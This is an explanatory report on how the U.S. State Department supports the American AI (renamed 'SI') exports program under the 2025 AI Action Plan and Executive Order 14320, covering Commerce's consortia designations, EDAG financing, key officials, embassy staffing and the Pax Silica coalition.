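# The State Department's role in promoting American AI exports under the 2025 AI Action Plan

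## What the 2025 plan and executive order ask of the State Department

In July 2025, two White House documents gave the U.S. Department of State a formal role in promoting American artificial intelligence (AI) abroad. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a policy paper, and *Executive Order 14320* (2025) is a presidential instruction on exporting the "American AI technology stack", which means everything an AI service needs to run, from the chips in a data center to the application on a user's screen. The Department of Commerce runs the resulting export program. The Secretary of State is responsible for the government-wide promotion strategy and chairs the group of agencies that coordinates federal financing.

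### A plan and an order

President Trump commissioned the Action Plan in Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, which gave three White House advisers 180 days to write it. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. State's export and diplomatic work falls under the third.

The 2025 AI Action Plan describes its contents as "policy recommendations", which are not binding. They still carry weight because they come from the president's own advisers. The link to the State Department was also unusually close, because Marco Rubio signed the plan as national security adviser while he was Secretary of State.

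An executive order has more force than the plan because departments must carry out the president's instructions as far as existing law allows. Under Section 5 of Executive Order 14320, each agency keeps the powers Congress gave it, and the work depends on the money Congress provides. The order also gives outside parties, such as AI companies, no right to enforce it in court.

### Why the administration wants other countries to use American AI

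The AI Action Plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. It argues that if American companies fail to meet foreign demand, buyers will turn to rivals, and American allies will come to depend on an adversary's technology. The executive order makes it US policy to reduce that dependence by spreading American systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave similar reasons in an International Trade Administration press release for the program's opening in April 2026, and added closer ties with allies as a benefit.

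*Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes a practical reason from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, for the government to promote whole stacks when American companies already sell the parts. Foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to navigate the many American products on offer, while Chinese companies sell ready-to-use packages. IAPS suspects a further motive, though it does not attribute this one to officials. American companies may neglect poorer markets because there is little revenue in them, whereas Washington has foreign policy reasons to want a presence there.

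IAPS also had two doubts about the idea. A buyer who receives everything from hardware to applications has little left to build, although the plan's goal is for allies to build on American technology. Companies also seldom build a data center for uses fixed in advance. Commerce later partly addressed the second objection. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a team of companies has to cover every layer of the stack, but any one sale may involve only some layers.

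### The five layers of a package

A full-stack AI export package is an offer to foreign buyers that covers five layers. Section 3 of the order defines them, and the team of companies behind an offer is a consortium. IAPS imagined one in which OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia build a data center together in a particular country. With a health ministry as the customer, the layers might look like this:

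1. **Hardware and cloud:** chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. Example: Nvidia chips in a data center that Microsoft operates.
2. **Data pipelines and labeling:** systems that collect data and prepare it for use. Example: software that gathers hospital scans and tags what they show.
3. **AI models and systems:** for example, a language model from OpenAI.
4. **Security:** protection for the models and the systems around them. Example: access controls that follow the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency, NIST.
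5. **Applications:** tools for a specific use. Example: a program that helps clinic staff to write up patient notes.

### From "AI" to "SI"

The American AI Exports Program has changed its name since the order created it. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the new term uses the existing legal definition of AI, and earlier orders, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The official term includes ordinary software, whereas the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses human beings.

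In October 2026, an internal cable told State Department staff to use the new "super intelligence" wording in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. Commerce's program became the American SI Exports Program, and Commerce chose 33 consortia under that name in November, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The office that receives proposals, formerly the National AI Center, is now the National SI Center (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). Usage is still mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on State's page about Pax Silica, its coalition for securing AI supply chains.

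### State's tasks in the Action Plan

The third pillar of the White House plan gives State a modest role in exports. Commerce is to collect proposals from consortia and select among them. It should then work with five bodies to close deals that meet American security requirements: the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, the Export-Import Bank, the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, the U.S. Trade and Development Agency and, listed last, State.

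The AI Action Plan asks the State and Commerce departments to lead jointly in using America's position in international organizations to argue for rules that favor innovation and American values. The plan says that too many efforts in bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union have favored burdensome regulation or have come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

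State and Commerce also share the lead on technology protection, which means keeping sensitive technology and research away from adversaries. This work covers universities and basic research, and the plan allows for new diplomatic campaigns where existing efforts fall short. Commerce has more power in this area because it writes export controls, the rules that require a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce rule from November 2026, extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so Commerce could lengthen the list without consulting State.

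State alone leads only one of the tasks, which is to write a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" for a global AI alliance in coordination with Commerce, Defense and Energy. Although "America's AI alliance" elsewhere in the pillar means the countries that buy American technology, this strategic plan is meant to persuade key allies to adopt export controls that complement American ones, so that they do not sell adversaries what American companies may not. If persuasion fails, the Action Plan suggests pressure through tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs. The rule extends American license requirements to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and secondary tariffs punish a country for its dealings with a third one. Commerce and Defense also have a role, since a neighboring recommendation puts them in charge of getting allies to adopt American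 controls.

### Section 3 of the order: State as adviser

The order keeps some of this division of labor and changes the rest. Section 3, which covers the export program, leaves Commerce in control. Commerce had 90 days to set up the program in consultation with the Secretary of State and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). When it evaluates proposals, it must also consult State, OSTP, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in later documents).

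Consultation lets State object to a package, for instance one aimed at a government it is in a dispute with, but does not give State a veto. According to the International Trade Administration, the Secretary of Commerce designates a package after finding that it serves the national interest, with no fixed scoring formula. Commerce also consults State and the other agencies before making an exception for a "national champion", a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the AI model for a package in its own country.

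American officials present designated packages to foreign buyers. Designation can also bring introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders, but it doesn't guarantee a license or financing.

### Section 4(a): the Economic Diplomacy Action Group

State has a stronger formal position on financing. Section 4(a) makes the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), which the Secretary of State chairs, responsible for coordinating federal financing tools to support designated packages.

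The Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG) predates the AI program. Congress provided for it in the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019. The relevant section, now codified as *Whole-of-government coordination and consultation to support United States economic and business interests*, gives the Secretary of State primary responsibility for coordinating federal support for American business abroad and makes the U.S. Trade Representative and the Secretary of Commerce vice-chairs of the group. President Biden did not establish EDAG until June 2024, when he sent a memorandum to the heads of eight agencies: State, Treasury, Agriculture, Commerce, the Trade Representative's office, the Agency for International Development, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. In the 2025 order, President Trump let the Office of Science and Technology Policy and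 the Small Business Administration appoint members as well.

Congress had developing countries largely in mind. The 2019 law refers repeatedly to "trade capacity building", which is aid that helps poorer countries trade, and requires the group to write a joint strategic plan for such aid. That plan is separate from the AI export strategy. The order thus gave a group with origins in development work the new job of arranging funding for AI projects in whatever markets Commerce approves.

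The order identifies the financing tools by citing statutes, and three agencies supply them:

- The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) makes direct loans and guarantees loans by others, so that foreign customers can buy American goods.
- The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) takes equity stakes, co-finances projects and guarantees credit. It also sells political risk insurance, which covers investors against events such as expropriation.
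- The U.S. Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies, usually before a buyer has committed to a project. Neither the 2019 law nor the 2024 memorandum lists it by name as a member of EDAG.

EDAG's members must use their tools for designated packages "to the maximum extent permitted by law", but each agency keeps its own legal powers and lending standards. As chair, the Secretary of State can call the lenders together and press them to prioritize a project, but cannot approve a loan. The sums involved may also matter less than they seem. Before Commerce issued its call for proposals, IAPS estimated that EXIM had more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity. It judged that even if EXIM and DFC spent everything they had on AI, the financing available to American companies would not grow by much. Partial funding could still lead exporters to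 do things they otherwise would not.

| Matter | Who decides | Who is consulted or coordinates | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a package | Secretary of Commerce | State, War, Energy and OSTP | Nobody: designation carries no money |
| Federal financing for a deal | EXIM, DFC or USTDA, each for itself | EDAG, under the Secretary of State | The agency that approves the support |
| Government-wide export strategy | Secretary of State | EDAG | The order provides no funds |
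| Adding countries to the November 2026 chip rule | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State or national security adviser | Does not apply |

### Section 4(c): the Secretary of State's six duties

The broadest of the six duties is to develop and carry out "a unified Federal Government strategy" for promoting American AI technologies and standards. In practice this would mean deciding which countries come first, what the United States offers them and which agency approaches them, then holding Commerce, the lenders and the embassies to those decisions. This duty gives State a larger role than it has in the Action Plan, where it is one of several agencies that help once Commerce has made its selection. Under the order, the Secretary of State is supposed to direct the whole campaign, including Commerce's program.

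The order sets no deadline for the strategy, although it gave Commerce one for the program, and it does not require State to publish it. The same is true of the alliance plan on export controls, which the Action Plan asks State to "develop", whereas it asks OSTP to publish a national research strategy. State could satisfy both requests with internal documents.

The duty to align technical, financial and diplomatic resources applies to individual packages. For example, an ambassador might raise an offer with the responsible minister while EXIM prepares a loan and American engineers answer questions about the power supply. State's pilot "concierge" service, which ExecutiveGov describes, is an early attempt at similar coordination. It helps partner countries and their industry leaders acquire hardware, software, and the power and cooling systems that a data center needs.

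State must also coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives and in partnerships with individual countries, such as the working group with the United Arab Emirates. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), State announced after a meeting in March 2026 that the Emirates would keep their access to American AI chips if they could show that they met security conditions. The two governments also agreed to further technical talks on export controls and investment screening, so the partnership evidently covers restrictions as well as promotion.

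Two of the duties concern foreign rules. State is to help partner countries create regulatory, data and infrastructure conditions that suit American AI systems, which could mean advising a ministry on a draft data law or on electricity for data centers. It is also to analyze market access, including technical barriers to trade, such as a certification rule that American cloud companies cannot meet. IAPS expects privacy and foreign investment rules to obstruct some deals and sees direct talks between governments as one of State's more useful potential contributions. But State's duty on market access is limited to analysis, and the order gives it no new power to retaliate against the barriers it finds.

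State's remaining duty under the order is to work with the Small Business Administration, "to the extent permitted under applicable law", to bring investment to small American companies that develop AI or make the equipment for it. A small maker of cooling systems, for example, could raise the capital it needs to supply a larger consortium. This domestic assignment is odd for a foreign ministry.

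Several of these duties overlap with work that Commerce does or has considered doing. Commerce's request for public comment on the program (Federal Register, 2025) listed help with foreign regulations and with finding export opportunities among the kinds of support companies might want. Both departments have staff abroad for such work, and the law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the program would draw on Commerce's commercial officers as well as State's diplomats and ambassadors. The order does not specify which department should contact a foreign buyer first.

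## Who leads the work at the State Department

Secretary of State Marco Rubio is responsible for the department's duties under the executive order and sends embassies instructions by cable. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one such cable from July 2026. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, does most of the public work on AI exports and oversees two bureaus involved in that work. Their counterparts at Commerce in 2026 have been Secretary Howard Lutnick; William Kimmitt, whose International Trade Administration runs the exports program; and David Fogel, who directs Commerce's trade officers abroad.

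| Official | Post | Part in AI exports | Latest public record in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of State | Answers for the government-wide strategy and chairs EDAG | July 2026 (cable to envoys) |
| Jacob Helberg | Under Secretary for Economic Affairs | Speaks for the department on AI exports | December 6, 2026 (visit to India) |
| Caleb Orr | Assistant Secretary for Economic, Energy, and Business Affairs | Runs support for American companies abroad | July 14, 2026 (testimony to Congress) |
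| Adam Cassady | Ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy | Heads the bureau that works on technical standards | August 7, 2026 (Senate confirmation) |

### Jacob Helberg

Before joining the department, Helberg led Google's global policy on search and later advised the chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, according to the Milken Institute's short biography *Jacob Helberg*. He also founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings Silicon Valley executives together with members of Congress. In his book *The Wires of War* (2021), he called for a stronger American strategy against China's technological ambitions. From 2022 to 2024 he sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and argued there for tariffs and for an American industry independent of China.

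Helberg backed Trump's presidential campaign from late 2023 or early 2024 and took office at the State Department in October 2025. He still held the post on December 6, 2026, when he arrived in New Delhi during a push for a trade deal, according to IANS's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026).

In the first half of 2026, Helberg described his views on economic statecraft, the use of economic tools for foreign policy ends, at the Council on Foreign Relations' public discussion *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. He wants his office to return to its origins in the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He says this means both defending American economic interests and using economics to reach strategic goals.

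Helberg contrasted investing public money directly in an industry, as the Biden administration did under the CHIPS Act, with using policy to encourage private investment, which he prefers. He describes State's initiatives as "products" and reasons that they will last if companies find them commercially useful. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because he also helped set up a fund that uses foreign aid money to attract private investment in supply chains.

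A test of commercial viability suits wealthy buyers, who can pay for data centers, better than the poorer markets that IAPS suspects American companies of neglecting. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State official for foreign assistance who spoke alongside Helberg, offered a partial solution. He suggested that aid money could pay for site preparation and construction, which would make a project more attractive to an American company. Lewin also credited Helberg with a "full stack model" for taking American technology into other economies, and said that the United States had in many ways lost to China in the race to supply 4G and 5G networks.

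Helberg's background has drawn criticism. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the federal government, profiled his industry affiliation and ties to the administration in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The concern has some substance because State helps to promote particular companies' products, and the Milken Institute biography calls him an early investor in several fast-growing technology companies without naming them. A few months before the profile appeared, Helberg presented closeness to industry as a strength, saying that every initiative was "completely in lockstep with some of our country's finest companies". That closeness may well make the initiatives more useful to exporters, but his remark does not address how State chooses among companies.

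### The cyberspace and digital policy bureau

State's tasks under the order also include promoting American AI standards, and the department has fewer specialists for this than it had at the start of 2025. The department created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 and made it a high priority by having it report to the deputy secretary. In April 2025 Rubio moved the bureau under the economic under secretary as part of a wider reorganization, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025).

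The department made deeper cuts in July 2025. It dismissed nine to 11 of the bureau's staff and divided the bureau's work among several offices, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing people familiar with the matter. The cybersecurity diplomats moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The old bureau kept the team for internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy, along with the managers of foreign cyber aid. The department also dismissed all five civil servants in the office of its special envoy for critical and emerging technology, which coordinated diplomacy on AI.

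Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the split "short-sighted and illogical" and predicted turf wars, because security and digital policy depend on each other. A State spokesperson replied that many of the offices the department was eliminating had outlived their purpose or duplicated others. Shortly before the cuts, Congress's audit office testified that the bureau had advanced global cyber policies but faced continuing challenges (GAO, *Cyber Diplomacy*, 2025).

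The new arrangement helps AI exports in one way, by putting the standards team and the export staff under the same boss, Helberg. The losses probably matter more. Five of the eight people who handled the bureau's relations with individual countries and regions lost their jobs. Security is also one of the five layers of an export package, so a foreign ministry with questions about both the security of an American system and the standards it follows may now have to deal with two bureaus.

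The Senate confirmed Cassady to head the bureau on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, in a package of more than 70 nominees. The post had been vacant since the start of Trump's second term. Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. At his hearing in April, he declined to say whether the United States should send advanced chips to China. It is unclear how much influence he will have after the reorganization, according to *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026).

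### Economic officers and the Commercial Diplomacy Enterprise

The economic sections of American embassies do much of the work abroad. Their officers promote trade and investment and coordinate with other agencies' staff at the post (Climate Leadership Council, 2025). A company can ask these officers or the ambassador for an introduction or for help with a foreign regulator, according to a guide on the legal website JD Supra. Orr's bureau supports the officers from Washington, where its commercial office helps American companies compete for foreign contracts.

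Commerce has its own network, the U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service, whose officers find buyers, research markets and argue for American companies before foreign governments. It has offices in about 40% of American embassies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service* (2026). In the other 60%, mostly in smaller economies, State's economic officers lead this work. About 60 embassies are formal "partner posts", where State officials provide the Commercial Service's services.

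Which department first approaches a buyer therefore depends partly on where the buyer is. Representative Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees Commerce's export work, called the Commercial Service the lead agency for the AI exports program around the world, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). Where the service has no office, an economic officer is likely to make the approach. Even where it has one, the ambassador has formal authority to coordinate all the agencies at the post.

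In April 2026 State launched the Commercial Diplomacy Enterprise to track this scattered work. It includes the department's first global database of commercial cases and a procedure for raising deals to senior officials across the government, including at Commerce, according to the congressional news service Legis1. The Meridian International Center's *Global Business Briefing with The Hon. Caleb Orr* (2026) summarizes a March 31 briefing at which Orr described the system. Each deal that a post is pursuing has a live entry that both the embassy and Washington update. Senior officials can see how far a deal has advanced and whether it is ready for them to step in. Previously they tended to respond to requests or meet whoever was in town.

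The system covers every industry, but it could help with AI packages. If a ministry were choosing between an American and a Chinese offer for a data center, the embassy could record the date of the decision, and Helberg could call the minister before then. This would require an officer at the embassy to hear of the tender in time and understand what the ministry wants to buy.

### Too few people for the job

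Two House subcommittees examined that problem on July 14, 2026, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a joint hearing on how the two departments divide the work. Orr and Fogel testified. Representative Young Kim, who chairs the East Asia and Pacific subcommittee, said that the Commercial Service had only about 200 personnel and reached roughly a third of American posts. Elsewhere, State officers without dedicated training often had to do the work. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), this led to gaps in coverage, unclear responsibilities and missed opportunities for American companies.

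Fogel answered that the service's offices covered about 95% of the world's economic output, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). His figure is compatible with Kim's because the service concentrates on large economies, which presumably also have most of the money for data centers. But Michael Kratsios's case for government promotion applied particularly to poorer countries, where an economic officer is most likely to work without a trade specialist.

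The administration has meanwhile tried to shrink the workforce it relies on. For the 2026 fiscal year, it proposed 313 staff for Global Markets, the Commerce unit that contains the Commercial Service, down from 678 in 2024. Congress did not enact that cut, but it reduced funding for the unit's parent, the International Trade Administration, by 8% from the previous year, to $562 million. The administration has asked for $420 million for 2027. The White House also proposed cutting State's funding by nearly half, according to Legis1.

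Kim's remedy is H.R. 9062, the Boost American Business Act, which she introduced in May 2026. It would train State personnel in commercial diplomacy where the Commercial Service is absent and create a specialist career track in the Foreign Service. State separately plans to retrain economic officers.

Some lawmakers would go further and move the Commercial Service to State. A proposal to do so came before the House Foreign Affairs Committee during the current Congress, but its backers withdrew it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a merger could reduce duplication and give commercial work more weight in embassies, but Commerce employees generally have stronger business experience, and State might put other foreign policy aims ahead of a sale. Similar complaints from businesses helped persuade President Carter to give Commerce the overseas commercial work in 1980.

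### What the departments count as gains

At the July hearing, Orr said State had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 20, 2025, and that these gains supported an estimated 1.4 million jobs. Commerce reported $428 billion for 2025. State's total covers almost 18 months, so it averages about $29 billion a month, compared with about $36 billion for Commerce.

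State also uses a looser standard than Commerce. It counts gains to which it "contributed", whereas Commerce counts deals that its client companies have verified. The two departments often work on the same deal, so adding their totals would probably count some sales twice. Both figures cover American business in general rather than AI exports specifically, including industries such as aircraft and energy, where a single contract can be worth billions of dollars.

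Both departments have a weak record on such measurement. In 2022 GAO found that State had set no targets for 10 of its 16 measures of economic and commercial diplomacy, so its performance on them could not be judged. Commerce did better in that review, meeting most of its targets. A year later, though, Commerce's inspector general found that the International Trade Administration had picked its most compelling stories about foreign trade barriers to report to Congress, which made its work look more successful than it was.

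### The case against a single lead department

The think tank CSIS reached a similar view of State's capacity in August 2026, after more than 50 interviews with current and former officials, congressional staff and people outside government. *A New Organizational Paradigm for Economic Statecraft at the U.S. State Department* describes economic officers as generalists who lack fluency in project finance and in technical fields such as digital infrastructure. An officer may learn a sector over two or three years and then rotate to another post, taking that knowledge along. In Washington, regional bureaus, which manage relations with particular countries, compete with bureaus organized by subject, and overlapping clearances slow projects.

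CSIS also identifies an "announcement gap", in which summits produce promises and officials often work out only afterwards who will turn them into financed projects. The interviews show what experienced people believe goes wrong, but not how often it happens, and the study focuses on energy and critical minerals. The diagnosis still seems relevant to AI packages because data centers also need project finance and technical knowledge, and they take a long time to build.

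CSIS would not put State or Commerce in sole charge of economic statecraft. State leads the embassies but lacks domestic expertise and regulatory authority. Commerce has the closest links with companies and controls export licenses, but it lacks the budget and standing to direct other agencies abroad. Staff in both departments gain little from helping another agency succeed, because neither Congress nor their performance reviews reward it.

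The same objection applies to the AI order, which divides the strategy, the program and the financing among different agencies, so Rubio has to rely largely on persuasion. CSIS proposes a White House Economic Security Council with explicit authority over how agencies carry out a strategy. Ideally, Congress would establish the council by law so that a new administration could not easily abolish it.

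## How State helps American AI reach foreign buyers

The State Department promotes American AI abroad by supporting the Commerce Department's export program and by leading a coalition called Pax Silica. Pax Silica mainly concerns AI supply chains, but State has added services and grants to it that can also bring customers to American companies.

### Commerce's program, step by step

Commerce formally launched the program on October 21, 2025, the last day the executive order allowed, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Commerce also opened a website to connect American companies with foreign buyers, according to Mintz, but companies had to wait more than five months to apply.

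| Step | Date or planned time | State's part |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 21, 2025 | Advised Commerce on setting up the program |
| Call for proposals | April 1 to June 30, 2026 | No formal role |
| Completeness check | Within 14 business days | No formal role |
| National-interest review | Within 60 days of a complete proposal | Advises Commerce, as do War, Energy and OSTP |
| First designations | November 16, 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce decides after hearing State |
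| Promotion abroad | After designation | Ambassadors and other diplomats present the packages |
| Applications for single deals | From November 30, 2026 | Advises Commerce on proposals |
| Licenses and financing | Deal by deal | Joins reviews of advanced-chip licenses and chairs EDAG |

State can also influence a deal through export licensing. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg confirmed that the department takes part in reviewing every export license for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. State could therefore support a package during selection and later object to a particular buyer.

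### Which packages qualify

The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that do not need a buyer when they apply. The International Trade Administration's call for proposals requires each team to have an "anchor member", an American company that files the proposal and deals with Commerce. An American subsidiary of a foreign group cannot take this role. The largest supplier in each of the five layers must also belong to the team.

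Commerce presumes that a package has enough American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware layer's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This test could be hard to pass, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. But the Secretary of Commerce can designate a package that falls short or turn down one that passes.

For an AI model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. A foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may still qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it. But Commerce will not accept one from a company in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, so a team could not build its package on a DeepSeek model.

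Companies from countries of concern also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The rule for equipment is less strict. Applicants must disclose hardware from such companies, which suggests Commerce expected some Chinese parts to remain in the data centers.

The exception for a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" applies only in its home country. A package for France could use a French company's language model, for example, but the team could not use that model in a package for Brazil. The exception helps State accommodate governments that want their own industry to have a share of the project.

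### 78 applications and 33 designations

Commerce announced in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) that it had received 78 applications. On November 16, 2026, it named the first 33 packages. It is unclear how many of the other 45 applications it has rejected. Unsuccessful teams may revise and resubmit their proposals.

The decisions took longer than Commerce had planned. A team that applied on the final day, June 30, could have expected an answer by about September 19, but the first designations came about eight weeks later. Teams that applied in April may have waited much longer, since Commerce had said it would consider proposals as they arrived but announced 33 together. Commerce had only stated the timetable as an intention, and the 60 days began only once it judged a proposal complete.

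A designated package joins what Commerce calls a "menu" for foreign buyers. Officials decide which benefits each package receives, and they do not have to promote it in any particular way. They may also support a competitor, including one outside the program. Commerce does not rank the packages, so an ambassador could be unsure which to promote when several of the 33 would suit the same ministry.

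Commerce began taking applications from "on-demand" consortia on November 30. Each consortium forms around one foreign opportunity and needs to supply only the layers that deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*.

### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, best known for software that companies use to manage their customers, confirmed on November 19 that it led one of the 33 teams. Stan, who reported the announcement for The Next Web, describes a package made largely from Salesforce's existing products:

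- **Hardware and cloud:** Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, which runs on US infrastructure.
- **Data:** Informatica, which handles data governance.
- **Models:** Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies.
- **Applications:** Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The rules also require a security layer that follows American or comparable cybersecurity standards. The result looks much closer to a cloud subscription than to the national data center that IAPS imagined. Commerce had said it would interpret the five layers broadly so that companies could offer what they were able to deliver.

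Suppose a labor ministry wanted AI agents to answer questions about unemployment benefits. The American embassy could introduce the minister to Kendall Collins, who leads the Salesforce bid and runs the company's government cloud business. If a local law prevented the ministry from keeping citizens' records on an American cloud, State could raise the problem with that country's government. EDAG could bring in a federal lender if the ministry needed credit, but Salesforce would still have to win the contract.

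### Would the sales happen anyway?

Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it may need little help from the program. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration must use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Federal help matters only if it changes the outcome, for example by persuading a buyer to choose an American system over a Chinese one or to accept stricter security. Otherwise, diplomats and lenders spend their limited time on sales that companies would have made without them.

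The selection rules partly address this. Applicants must describe the foreign competition in their target markets. Commerce also considers a proposal stronger if buyers there are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if American officials could influence the choice.

But this is a preference, and Commerce can designate a package for any market. The four considerations it lists are compliance with the rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. None of them covers whether the companies would make the sale without help. Commerce also has no limit on the number of packages it can designate, so it never has to choose the ones that need its support most. And because pre-set teams do not have to name a buyer, officials cannot yet know which sales they would affect.

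The November list partly supports the critics. On the day of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to be included. Companies that large can usually reach a foreign minister on their own. The program also chose at least one less established company, Armada (2026), which describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". An embassy introduction could help a company like that much more.

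Federal financing could still draw the large companies on the list into the poorer markets that IAPS suspects them of neglecting, so their presence does not prove the criticism right. The program's effect will depend on where officials promote the packages and what they offer.

The on-demand round should make the effect of government support easier to judge, because officials can ask what would happen to a specific deal without it. It also increases the risk that Winter-Levy and Tawil describe, since a company that has already found its buyer may need the least help.

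No one appears to have publicly announced a signed sale or federal loan for a designated package by early December 2026. This is weak evidence against the program, because three weeks is a short time to finance a data center or win a government contract.

A very large chip deal went ahead without any apparent use of the program. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers. For a wealthy buyer like Qatar, permission to import the chips probably matters more than a place on the menu or a federal loan.

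### Pax Silica

State launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The first signatories besides the United States were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Helberg told reporters that the coalition's members manufacture and operate parts of the supply chain, whereas members of the earlier Minerals Security Partnership were mainly buyers. State judges candidates for membership by what they can contribute and how closely they align with American geopolitical priorities.

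Membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. At a summit in June, Helberg announced that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week. This brought his total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), but a State funding notice with an August deadline mentions only 16 partners.

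Many countries joined the coalition while its financing, standards and procurement coordination were still at an early stage, although Durante, an analyst at the National University of Singapore, had predicted in Fortune (2025) that expansion would depend on such "concrete mechanisms". Signing requires little of a government, so the number of members is a poor measure of what the coalition has achieved.

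The pilot "concierge" service is the part of Pax Silica closest to Commerce's program. It starts with a buyer's needs, while Commerce's program starts with a seller's proposal, so the two could work well together. For example, if a ministry wanted a health records system, a concierge officer could show the ministry the relevant packages from Commerce's menu.

The concierge and the National SI Center could also compete. The International Trade Administration describes its center as the primary national gateway for American exports of this technology, so a foreign official might not know which of the two to contact.

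### State's grants for trade and technology

State also has some money of its own to spend. In the summer of 2026 it offered up to $50 million for a system to check and speed up shipments of AI-related goods, starting in Panama. American companies, nonprofit organizations and universities could apply until August 20, and State expected to make between one and three awards. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* describes how a shipment of servers, for example, might pass through the system:

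1. The importer submits security filings and cargo lists, and AI software looks for anomalies.
2. The software compares the declared contents with X-ray images and photographs, looking for a wrong quantity or an unexpected density.
3. Goods that pass can enter a registry of trusted shippers, whose cargo customs officers handle in a "Fast Lane".
4. A cryptographically signed record, which is hard to alter unnoticed, follows the goods to the destination port.

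State wants the platform to replace a rival country's logistics system, which it regards as insecure and a possible tool for economic pressure. If the pilot works, State plans to extend it to other partners and expects someone other than the US government to pay for it after that.

The funding notice links this work to the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320. The connection with exports is partly indirect, because faster customs checks would help American servers reach their buyers but would not create demand for them. The customs software would itself be an American AI product that State pays for and a foreign government uses. Helberg's office and Caleb Orr's bureau would approve every foreign participant, which would give State far more control than it has over any package in Commerce's program.

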